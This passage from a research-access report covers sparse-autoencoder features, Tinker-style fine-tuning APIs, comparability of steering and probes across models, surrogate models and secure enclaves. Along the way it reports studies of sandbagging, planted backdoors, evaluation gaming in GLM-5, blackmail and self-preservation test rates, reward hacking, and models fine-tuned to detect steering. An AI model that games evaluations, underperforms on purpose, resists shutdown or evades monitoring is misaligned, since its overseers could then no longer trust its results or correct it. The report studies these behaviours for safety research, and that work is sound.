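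The training data affects what a dictionary contains. Goodfire found that training on a million real chat conversations produced the best features for steering a chat model. Features learned from ordinary web text transferred less well, and a broader mixture of data produced more features that were rarely or never active. Whoever trains the dictionary also chooses the layer, the number of features and the value of β.

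A feature's label can change even when the dictionary stays the same. Neuronpedia used a newer AI model to rewrite many of its labels for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 dictionaries, so the same search may now lead to a different feature. A researcher who wants others to repeat an experiment should record the dictionary's version and the feature's number, not just its label.

Each dictionary also has its own errors. In the worked example, a dictionary that found only the one feature, at strength 0.2, would rebuild the activation as (0.12, 0, 0.16), leaving an error of (0.88, 0.5, −0.66). After steering, a host that keeps this error gets (2.08, 0.5, 0.94), as before, while a host that drops it passes only (1.2, 0, 1.6) to the next layer and loses everything the dictionary missed.

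Goodfire measures the damage from imperfect reconstruction with the ratio

(L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal prediction error, L_SAE is its error when it runs on rebuilt activations, and L_zero is its error when zeros replace those activations. If these were 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the ratio would be (2.2 − 2.0) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 0.05. A ratio of 0 means no damage. A standard could require hosts to publish this figure, although it would not show which concepts were missing.

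Anthropic and Goodfire defined steering "strength" differently. In its 2024 evaluation, Anthropic added a fixed amount of a feature's direction, whereas Goodfire set the feature to a chosen value. In the worked example, adding 2.0 gives (2.2, 0.5, 1.1), and setting the feature to 2.0 gives (2.08, 0.5, 0.94). Anthropic also steered the user's question along with the model's answer, and thought this might have made its results less precise.

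Outsiders lack a closed model's activations, so the developer would normally have to train the dictionary and could decide which features to reveal. Goodfire removed many harmful features from its 2024 demonstration and invited safety researchers to request them. A developer that did the same might hide the features that an evaluator of deception needs. Outsiders could check the labels if the interface returned the texts that activate each feature, and they could study concepts missing from the dictionary if it accepted their own vectors.

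## Can training operations be standardized in the same way?

For open-weight models, training has proved easier to standardize than reading or changing activations. The AI company Thinking Machines runs a training service called Tinker, and several other organizations have built services that accept the same calls. For closed models, access to training is shrinking. OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service, and the services other companies still offer rarely give researchers control over how the training works.

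### Why researchers train models they do not hold

Bucknall and Trager included fine-tuning in their research API, and most of the alignment papers they counted used fine-tuning. Safety researchers have at least three uses for it.

One use of training is to draw out hidden abilities. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model is deliberately failing a chemistry test. The evaluator can train it on correct answers to a few of the questions and then ask it the rest. If its score rises by more than a few examples could explain, the model probably had the knowledge already.

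Researchers also build models with known flaws as test cases. One team might train a model to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears, then ask a second team to find the flaw. Because the first team knows the answer, it can score the second team's methods. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so a good score is only partial evidence that a method would work on an ordinary model.

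The third use is to measure how durable safety training is. A researcher trains a model on harmful examples and records how many it takes before the model stops refusing. The measurement matters most for models that the public can fine-tune, but it can also show whether one method of safety training is more durable than another.

### A training loop on Tinker

According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the researcher writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and supplies the data and the loss function, which calculates the number that training tries to reduce. Thinking Machines does the heavy computation on its own GPUs. A durability test might look like this, in slightly simplified code:

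```
client = service.create_lora_training_client(base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B").result()
for batch in harmful_examples:
    grads = client.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    update = client.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
    grads.result(); update.result()
    sampler = client.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client().result()
    answers = sampler.sample(test_prompt, 20, settings).result()
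client.save_state("after-training").result()
```

`forward_backward` runs the examples through the model, calculates the loss, and works back through the layers to find the gradient for each trainable weight. `optim_step` uses these gradients to update the weights. `sample` generates 20 answers from the updated model, and the researcher can check these answers for refusals. `save_state` stores the result of the training.

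The toy model from the first section shows what the two training calls do. For the training example "Grass is blue", the forward pass gives a cross-entropy loss of 6.05, the negative log-probability of "blue". The backward pass gives the gradient that lowered the single trainable weight from 1 to 0.81 in a plain gradient step of size 0.1. Tinker's standard optimizer, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the first step is about equal to the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight would fall to 0.90 and the probability of "green" would fall from 95.0% to 94.5%.

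The program sends both training calls before it waits for either result. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that the GPUs work in fixed rounds, called clock cycles, each of which can include training steps for several users. Calls sent together run in the same cycle. A program that waits for the first result before sending the second call needs three cycles per step.

### Custom losses without sending code

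Researchers who want a different training objective can write their own loss function in Python. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how Tinker handles this without sending the function to the server:

1. The server runs the model and returns the log-probability of each target token.
2. The researcher's computer calculates the loss from these log-probabilities, and how much the loss would change with each one.
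3. The server receives those rates of change and uses them to calculate the gradients for the weights.

One of the company's own examples, which has no practical purpose, adds up the squares of the log-probabilities. If two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.0, the loss is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. The rates of change are twice the log-probabilities, −1 and −4. The server needs only these two numbers because of the chain rule:

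∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂ℓ(i)) × (∂ℓ(i)/∂θ)

Here L is the loss, θ is the model's trainable weights and ℓ(i) is the log-probability of token i. The researcher's computer provides the first factor and the server provides the second.

The extra forward pass increases computation by half and can triple the time per step. In return, the host avoids the risk of running users' code. NNsight took on that risk when it moved from graphs to Python. Thinking Machines' newer client reference, *TrainingClient*, also lists custom losses that run on the server in a single pass, so the company now offers both methods.

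### How adapters let users share a model

Tinker trains models by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The host leaves the original weights alone and adds a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, beside some of the large ones. If a large matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the adapted model computes

y = Wx + B(Ax)

leaving out a constant scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. The matrix A compresses x to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B expands them back to full size. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

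If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 holds 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. The adapters for 100 users would take up about 1.6 times as much memory as W, whereas 100 separately trained copies would take up 100 times as much. AdamW also keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, so with LoRA it keeps them only for the adapter.

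The host can therefore keep one copy of W in memory for everyone and add each user's B(Ax) when processing that user's text. One researcher's training cannot affect another's because W never changes. Moritz and Griggs, who work on the open-source training library SkyRL, think a single base model could serve thousands of users this way.

LoRA restricts what training can do, however, because it can only change each matrix by the product of two thin matrices. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, but the company also sells the service. In a durability test, a model that still refuses after LoRA training might stop refusing after full fine-tuning. A rival company, Fireworks AI, offers full fine-tuning on dedicated machines, which customers must arrange with its staff, according to its *Own your intelligence*.

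### Models, prices and the missing activations

In late 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists models from Qwen3.5-4B to Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The list also includes DeepSeek, GLM and Nemotron models, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and Thinking Machines' own Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights are on Hugging Face. The list has no Claude or Gemini models, and none of OpenAI's closed models.

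Small experiments are cheap. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each use 1.5 million training tokens, which would cost $0.66 on Qwen3-8B and $48 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, plus the cost of sampling.

Models do not stay on Tinker's list for long. Thinking Machines retired 19 of them on June 12, 2026, including every Llama model, so researchers can no longer repeat Llama experiments there. But they can download the weights they have trained and use them elsewhere.

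Researchers also need to download the weights to study what the training changed inside the model, because none of the documented methods of Tinker's training client returns activations. A researcher could train a flawed model on Tinker, then load the weights into NNsight on another machine to look for the flaw. The lack of activations also limits custom losses, which can use only log-probabilities. A researcher could not, for example, train a model to hide its lies from a probe and then test whether the probe still worked.

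Fireworks AI comes closer. Its *Loss Functions* describes an option that gives the researcher's loss function a "pooled hidden state", a single vector that is either the average of the model's internal vectors over the text or the vector for the last token. The documented call lets the researcher choose between these two, but doesn't let them choose which layer the vector comes from.

Thinking Machines' documentation is inconsistent about whether `forward_backward` returns gradients. The client reference lists them among the results, but the guide to loss functions describes the results as outputs such as each token's log-probability. Either way, users can decide how to compute the gradients and when to apply them, which is enough to run the training.

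### Who else accepts the same calls?

SkyRL's developers released a first open-source server for Tinker's calls in October 2025. In February 2026, Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced that any script written for Tinker could run unchanged on a researcher's own GPUs through SkyRL. They complained that researchers usually write a new training method for one framework, and that moving it to another takes days or weeks. They proposed Tinker's calls as the basis for an open standard.

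Commercial hosts have copied the calls too. Baseten's *Migrate from Tinker* says that most Tinker code runs on the company's Loops service after one change to the installation. Fireworks AI uses the same main calls and data types and has a migration guide for Tinker users. Two other projects, Twinkle (*Tinker Client*) and TuFT, let people run their own servers and connect to them with Tinker's client software. Together AI's *API Reference* lists operations called `forward_backward` and `optim_step`, though matching names alone do not make its server compatible with Tinker.

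This is good evidence that a de facto standard for training open-weight models is emerging. But it comes from the developers of these services and does not show how many researchers move their scripts between them.

The calls are easy to copy partly because they contain almost no details of the model's architecture. A read request has to specify a layer and a component, while `forward_backward` takes text and a loss function and works the same way for a dense model or a mixture of experts. A Tinker user can switch models by changing one string.

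Standard training operations still don't hide every difference between models. Tinker lets users choose whether to attach adapters to the attention blocks, the MLP blocks or the output matrix. Baseten fixes this choice for each model family and rejects scripts that specify anything else. It trains the attention and MLP blocks on most models, but attention and the output matrix on Kimi K2.5 VL. Rounding can also matter. Fireworks AI warns that small numerical differences between the program that generates text and the one that trains on it can spoil reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Two hosts could therefore accept the same script and produce models that behave differently.

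### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Customers of a closed developer's fine-tuning service typically upload examples, choose a few settings and wait for a finished model. In Anthropic's sample code for fine-tuning Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the settings are the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate. The user does not write the loss function or see the gradients.

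OpenAI has offered a bit more control, including graders, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. But it is winding the service down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives three dates:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
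| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. But by mid-May 2026, a safety researcher who had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model was too late to start. The notice covers self-serve fine-tuning, so OpenAI could still make private arrangements with researchers.

Anthropic's offering is less clear. The edition of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* for Amazon's European cloud lists Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, while Anthropic's sample code names the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither is one of Anthropic's most capable models.

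Amazon gives customers much deeper access to its own Nova models. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced a service that lets customers start from checkpoints saved at early, middle or late stages of training, mix Amazon's training data with their own, and run reinforcement learning with a reward function in their own environment. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* says customers need an approved subscription, and that adjustable content moderation is available for two of the older models. Adjustable moderation could matter for durability tests, which need harmful training examples.

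### What could carry over to closed frontier models

Most of Tinker's design would work without giving researchers the weights. The host can keep each LoRA adapter on its own machines and let the researcher who owns it train it and sample from it. Commercial hosts are familiar with LoRA, which Microsoft already uses in its fine-tuning service.

| Operation | What the researcher receives | Prospects on a closed model |
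|---|---|---|
| Train on supplied examples | Answers from the trained model | Companies have sold this for years, but OpenAI is withdrawing it |
| Train with the researcher's own reward function | Sampled text to score | Amazon offers this for Nova |
| Train with a custom loss | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | Technically simple if the developer is willing to return them |
| Train with a loss on activations | Activations | Requires read access as well |
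| Download raw gradients | Numbers that can reveal activations | Unnecessary for training |
| Start from a checkpoint before safety training | Answers from a less restricted model | Amazon offers early checkpoints of Nova |

Custom losses are harder to offer than custom rewards because they depend on log-probabilities, which some ordinary APIs withhold. A developer that wanted to keep log-probabilities private could offer built-in losses, as Tinker does in addition to custom ones, and compute them itself. Researchers could then choose among known methods but not create new ones.

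Developers have a good reason not to return raw gradients. For a matrix that computes y = Wx, the gradient from a single token is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ

Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x, the activation that entered the matrix. An adapter's gradients have a similar form, so a host that returned them would give some read access, even if unintentionally. Individual activations are harder to recover from a gradient summed over many tokens, but a researcher could submit very short texts. A downloaded adapter may reveal some of the same information, since training builds it from these gradients.

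Checkpoints from before safety training pose no technical problem, because a request can select one by name like any other model. Tinker's late-2026 list includes two, the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Nova Forge offers early checkpoints commercially without publishing the weights. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic would offer such checkpoints would depend on how much they trust the researcher, since the model would have few of the restraints they normally add before release.

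## Would a shared interface make findings comparable across models?

A shared interface can let the same code run on two models. To compare the models, a researcher also needs the code to measure the same quantity in both, and the conclusion from one to hold for the other. Suppose a lie-detection probe runs on both models without software errors and flags 12% of the first model's answers and 3% of the second's. The first model may lie more often, or the probe may be less sensitive in the second. The probe may also respond to role-play instead of lying in one of them.

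### One request, two doses

The same steering request can change one model's activations proportionally more than another's, which can make the results hard to compare even through a shared interface. Suppose the residual stream at the chosen layer has a typical length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) of 40 in model A and 400 in model B. If a researcher adds a steering vector of length 8 to both, the vector is 20% as long as A's stream but only 2% as long as B's.

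Most transformers normalize the residual stream before each block, so the effect of adding a vector depends largely on how far it turns the stream. A vector at right angles to the stream would turn model A's by about 11 degrees and model B's by about 1 degree. The researcher might conclude that B is less responsive to the concept, when the vector turned B's stream only about a tenth as far.

An interface could define strength as a share of the stream's typical length, so that a strength of 20% for B would be a vector of length 80. Even then, 20% might have more effect in one model than in the other, because some directions influence the output more than others. Researchers would do better to test a range of strengths on each model and compare the resulting curves.

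A standard for comparable measurements would have to cover several other settings too:

| Setting | How it can spoil a comparison | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Layer 28 is two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2 9B but less than halfway through Kimi K2 Thinking | Give the depth as a fraction, and report nearby layers |
| Normalization | The same vector gives different doses | Scale strength to the stream's typical length at that layer |
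| Prompts behind a probe | The probe may learn the layout of the prompts | Publish the prompts and use the same set for every model |
| Threshold | A score of 0.5 may be rare in one model and common in another | Choose thresholds that flag the same share of a common set of ordinary texts |
| Precision | Rounding shifts the activations | State the number format, and repeat a sample at higher precision |
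| Model version | The developer may change the model without changing its name | Return an exact version identifier with every result |

The prompts are probably the hardest to get right. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that prompt format can confound probes for evaluation awareness. For example, if all the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and all the ordinary ones are chats, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting multiple choice.

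### Do models represent things alike?

Common settings would help more if models organized information in similar ways. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments suggesting that they largely do. Lee and colleagues compared the vectors that models of 1 to 70 billion parameters assign to tokens, and found nearly the same geometry at every size, with correlations above 0.9. They then used a simple map fitted between models to move seven steering vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models into the 8-billion-parameter version. The transferred vectors worked about as well as ones made for the larger model, across the whole range of steering strengths.

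Oozeer and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, and found a vector that disabled it in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. A small neural network translated this vector for a larger Qwen model and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5% in both.

Both experiments needed a translation between the two models, and fitting that translation requires internal data from both. An interface that returned activations would let outsiders try to fit one for closed models. Without a translation, sending the same vector to two models has no clear meaning, and it is impossible if their residual streams differ in width.

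Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked whether the same change to a prompt has the same effect on different models. The researchers, who work at Meta, gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they calculated the log-odds:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · v

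Here z is the normalized residual stream after the last layer, and v is the difference between the output matrix's vectors for "yes" and "no". They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time. They call the resulting drop in the log-odds the sentence's attribution:

Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v)

A sentence's attribution therefore depends on how much removing it changes z and how closely that change aligns with v. Suppose v has length 1 and removing a sentence subtracts a vector of length 5 from z in each of two models. If the cosine between that vector and v is 0.4 in one model and 0 in the other, the log-odds drop by 2 in the first and stay the same in the second.

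Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of models with r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The medians on BoolQ were:

| Quantity compared | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | All 11 | 0.72 |
| Attribution of each sentence | All 11 | 0.45 |
| Attribution of each word | All 11 | 0.17 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 5 open | 0.90 |
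| Size of the change in z | 5 open | 0.84 |
| Alignment of the change with v | 5 open | 0.20 |

Reading the same internal quantity from many models can show close agreement on something that has little to do with their answers. Models spread their attention in almost the same way, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions, with a median r² of 0.002. Similar attention therefore doesn't establish that models reach their answers in the same way.

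Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models that agree on an answer often disagree on the reason for it. Part of the gap between the medians of 0.72 for log-odds and 0.45 for attributions arises because models get the same questions right, which raises their agreement on log-odds. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for log-odds and 0.43 for attributions. Among the "no" questions, they were 0.41 and 0.43. Measurement noise doesn't explain the limited agreement on attributions, since repeated measurements of the same model agreed at 0.91 or better.

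### Same method, different results

Findings about evaluation awareness do not carry over reliably from one model to another. Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5 games evaluations, meaning that it behaves differently because it recognizes a test. They found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 but did not see the same pattern in smaller models. Kimi K2.5 was about equally likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario whether or not it mentioned being tested, so awareness does not always lead to gaming.

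Later versions of these models differ too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety-testing lab in Singapore, measured evaluation awareness of 60% in Kimi K2.6 and 39% in GLM 5.1 on its version of an Anthropic test.

Steering experiments have also produced different results. Suppressing evaluation awareness made Claude Opus 4.6 misbehave somewhat more, but in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a similar suppression hardly changed the self-preservation score of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, while steering toward awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. The two experiments used different tests and vectors, so their results don't necessarily conflict. With a common interface to both models, researchers could run both tests on each to find out whether they do. The self-preservation researchers also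 wanted to steer Claude 4.5 Haiku but could not.

Even within one model, it is hard to know what a steering vector has changed. The UK institute's researchers repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5 in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. As a control, they made a vector from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering toward "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering toward "top shelf" led to no blackmail and frequent remarks about being in a test.

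The summary is weak evidence for the details, but other experiments point to the same problem:

- *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness in GPT-OSS-20b about as much as features related to scheming.
- *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* made a vector that separates automated from human graders. Steering toward automated grading made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly improved its behavior in one about blackmail.

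A standard steering experiment should therefore include several unrelated vectors of the same strength and more than one scenario. These controls multiply the number of runs, so they would be impractical if the host allowed researchers only a few steering requests.

Researchers can also test the method on a model with a flaw they planted. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector made it act as if it were deployed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used a similar planted marker, vectors worked less well than prompts. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. A frontier model might not believe such a statement, but the result shows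 that a vector can fail to fully suppress awareness even when researchers know what to look for.

### Models that detect steering

Steering experiments usually assume that the model cannot tell that someone has changed its activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether models could learn to detect such changes. They fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether a vector had been added and which concept it stood for. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones.

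Before the fine-tuning, the models rarely did better than chance. Afterward, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model detected only 43%. No model falsely reported a vector on the unsteered test prompts.

Detection depended heavily on the dose. In Gemma 2 9B it was near zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2. Rivera and Africa had expected a sharp threshold of this kind from a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the signal compared with the noise is

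SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α is the steering strength, v is the vector, and Σ describes how activations normally vary. A vector is easier to detect if it is strong or points in a direction where activations normally vary little.

Detection also depended on the vector's direction. Rivera and Africa derived vectors by ten other methods and gave them all the same length. The model detected at least 67% of the vectors from methods whose directions were close to those in its training (cosine above 0.6), and almost none from the rest. Two studies that steer the same concept at the same strength could therefore differ in whether the model detects the steering, just because they derived their vectors differently.

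Detecting the vector did not help the models resist it. On factual questions, the fine-tuned models gave the intended wrong answer under steering 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

This is not a reason to discard existing steering results, because the models needed special training to detect steering. Rivera and Africa cite an earlier test in which production Claude models detected added vectors only unreliably. But the training took only four passes over the data, and a later model might acquire the ability another way. If a model detected that someone was suppressing its representation of a test, the suppression would be a sign that it was being tested.

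Evaluators could ask a steered model whether it notices anything unusual and report the detection rate with their results. A "no" would not rule out detection, however. Rivera and Africa cite work on open models that found the final layers suppressing signals of detection inside the network, so evaluators would also need read access to check for those signals.

### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

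Researchers who can't see inside a closed model often study a surrogate, an open-weight model they hope works the same way. Chlenski and colleagues also compared five open models with models they could reach only through an API. The median r² was 0.67 for log-odds and 0.40 for attributions, almost the same as between pairs of open models. The API group appears to include three hosted Llama models alongside GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so these medians don't describe closed models alone.

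Averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the top third of prompts, ranked by how strongly a single sentence supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

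These results cover multiple-choice tasks and the removal of text from prompts. Chlenski and colleagues did not test whether steering vectors, features or the results of activation patching carry over to closed models. They recommend checking a surrogate against its target on the kind of claim a researcher wants to make. For attributions, this check requires only log-probabilities, but they had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because those models don't return them. An interface that offered log-probabilities would make the check possible for these models, and one that returned activations would let researchers compare internals directly.

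Surrogates are also unreliable for studying the effects of training. Anthropic reported that models became misaligned on unrelated tests after learning reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models and tools because they lacked Claude's weights and the details of its training. Their models consistently learned to exploit the scoring. The models were severely misaligned on some tests, but the rates were not consistently high across tests. Researchers without access to Claude cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from the model, the training setup or the original finding.

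### Small "analog" models

A developer could make a better surrogate than outsiders can, because it has the closed model's training data and outputs. Upadhyay and colleagues, at the AI company Martian, want a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture and the same training data and objectives. The developer would also train it on the large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the large model, or 5 to 50 billion for a model with a trillion.

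Upadhyay and colleagues argue that safety methods developed on the analog would transfer to the full model. Their main evidence includes the two transfer experiments described above, one of which was led by Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal. The larger model in those experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog.

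Behavior that appears only in large models is a more serious problem. If evaluation gaming occurs in GLM-5 but not in smaller models, outsiders studying a small analog might find none and could wrongly conclude that the full model has none either. Distillation might pass some of this behavior on to the analog, but someone would have to check the full model to find out whether it did.

The estimated cost is also too low for what the proposal requires. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so if a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, 5,700 GPU-hours would cover about 170 billion tokens. Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens, and the analog is supposed to use the same data as the frontier model.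 At 15 trillion tokens, the initial training would cost about $6 million, which a frontier developer could still afford.

Publishing an analog would also give away some of the developer's work, and nobody could recall the weights if they proved dangerous. Upadhyay and colleagues respond with the size limit, the delay and a security evaluation before release. These precautions reduce the risk, but a smaller, more restricted analog is a less faithful copy of the model people want to understand.

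An analog would be most useful for developing methods cheaply. To test whether a result holds for the full model, researchers would still need a developer to run the experiment on it, or an interface to run it themselves.

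## Who should host the access?

Outside researchers could access a closed model's internals on the developer's own servers, on a neutral organization's machines, in a secure enclave, or at a desk inside the company. The choice of host determines who sees the evaluators' queries. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators may want to keep their queries private so that they can reuse a test.

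| | Developer's servers | Neutral host | Secure enclave | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Developer | Developer and host | Developer, plus a protected copy in the enclave | Developer |
| Who can see an experiment? | Developer | Host | Whoever the two sides agree on | Developer |
| Who can stop it? | Developer | Host | Either side beforehand, then whoever runs the machine | Developer |
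| Is it the deployed model? | Outsiders can't easily check | Only if the developer keeps the copy up to date | Provable if the public service also proves what it runs | Evaluators can inspect the live system |
| Main cost | Adding the interface to the serving software | A second set of machines, and their security | Slower runs, contracts and code review | Staff time on both sides |
| How soon for new models? | Before release, if the developer agrees | After the developer delivers a copy | After setup and approval | During training |

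### The developer's own servers

The simplest arrangement is to leave the weights where they are and have the developer extend the software that serves its model, so that researchers can read and change the model's internals over the internet. The extra computation can be modest, since vLLM-Lens ran about a fifth slower than plain vLLM in its developers' benchmark. Model developers already let some evaluators send text to models before release, and could give those evaluators access to the internals at the same time.

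The drawback is that the developer can read every experiment, turn away researchers whose work might embarrass it, and end a study early, as the terms of Anthropic's steering beta allowed.

Researchers also have to trust that the research service runs the same model that customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an auditor with an employee's account could analyze a model's answers over time for signs that it has changed. A researcher could similarly compare answers from the research service and the public one, although small differences would be hard to detect.

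Shevlane pointed out that developers could let others decide who gets access. An outside committee could then choose the projects while the developer ran the machines. This would reduce favoritism, but the developer could still watch the experiments and switch them off.

### A neutral host

Shevlane's central hub would host models from many developers. Researchers could apply once, learn one system and deal with staff who have no commercial interest in the results. NDIF is the closest thing to such a hub, but the models it is known to offer all have open weights, which it can download without anyone's permission. To put a closed model on NDIF, the developer would have to hand over the weights, its most valuable file.

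*TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for keeping test questions private, explains that when a third party holds the model, everyone relies on it to keep the weights and architecture secret. A break-in at a hub could expose several companies' models at once. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights in order to keep a test secret.

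A hub might need the developer's serving code as well as the model's weights. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, wanted to run the company's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using only layers from open-source libraries, but decided that removing Google's own code would take too much engineering. A hub would have to protect such code too, and install a new version whenever the developer changed it.

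The hub would also have to pay for its own machines. NDIF's largest machine has eight H200 GPUs, the same number that an open model with about 744 billion parameters used in a recent test. A hub that kept several such models loaded would need several of these machines.

Closed models sometimes run on another company's hardware. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to Claude. But that arrangement brings Anthropic revenue, and ordinary customers can't read or change Claude's activations. An academic hub would bring a developer less revenue and expose it to more risk.

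A hub could avoid holding the weights by acting as a broker. It would vet researchers, check that their requests follow a common format and forward the requests to the developers' servers. Researchers would still apply once and learn one system, but the developers would see the experiments and could stop them.

### How attestation works

Secure enclaves are meant to remove the need to trust whoever runs the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that the operator can't read it, and the enclave can prove which software it is running, a process called attestation.

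Trask and colleagues describe a procedure for a developer that wants to protect its weights and an evaluator who wants to protect a test:

1. The two sides agree on the software that will run in the enclave. Anyone with the source code can rebuild it and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. One side rents and starts the machine. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control.
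3. The chip puts the hashes in a report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. The report also contains a random number from the person checking it, which proves that the report is new.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
5. If they match, the developer sends its weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The evaluator sends the test in the same way.
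6. Both sides approve the code for the test. The enclave runs it and releases the results to whoever they have agreed should get them.
7. The side that started the machine shuts it down, and the hardware destroys the key that encrypted the memory.

If the operator secretly adds a line of code that copies the weights to an outside disk, the software's hash changes. The developer then finds a mismatch in step 4 and never sends the weights.

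The side that starts the machine can turn it off at any time, but gets no other special powers. If the evaluator rents the machine, the developer can refuse an experiment in advance but can't interrupt it.

Attestation proves which software is running, but that software may still have a flaw that lets data out. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that a manufacturer and a cloud company could defeat the protection by working together.

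Attestation also doesn't automatically prove that the enclave has the right model. The agreed software would have to hash the weights, and the developer would have to prove that its public service uses weights with the same hash. It could do this by serving customers from enclaves too. This approach is called confidential inference, and Anthropic hosts a whitepaper on it that covers attestation and model loading.

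### Limits on what leaves the enclave

The results of an experiment on internals could leak secrets, so the enclave also needs export limits. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed an architecture that would restrict and monitor the data that leaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) briefly describe the design in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work at Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform for the prototype and sells it, so they have a reason to present the results favorably.

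The simplest kind of limit caps the size of the output. The experiment runs inside the enclave, and a checkpoint measures the size of the results before releasing them. If the checkpoint allows one megabyte a day, an evaluator could take out 250,000 probe scores of four bytes each, but residual-stream readings for only 69 tokens from one layer of a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking. At that rate, copying a trillion weights at one byte each would take about 2,700 years.

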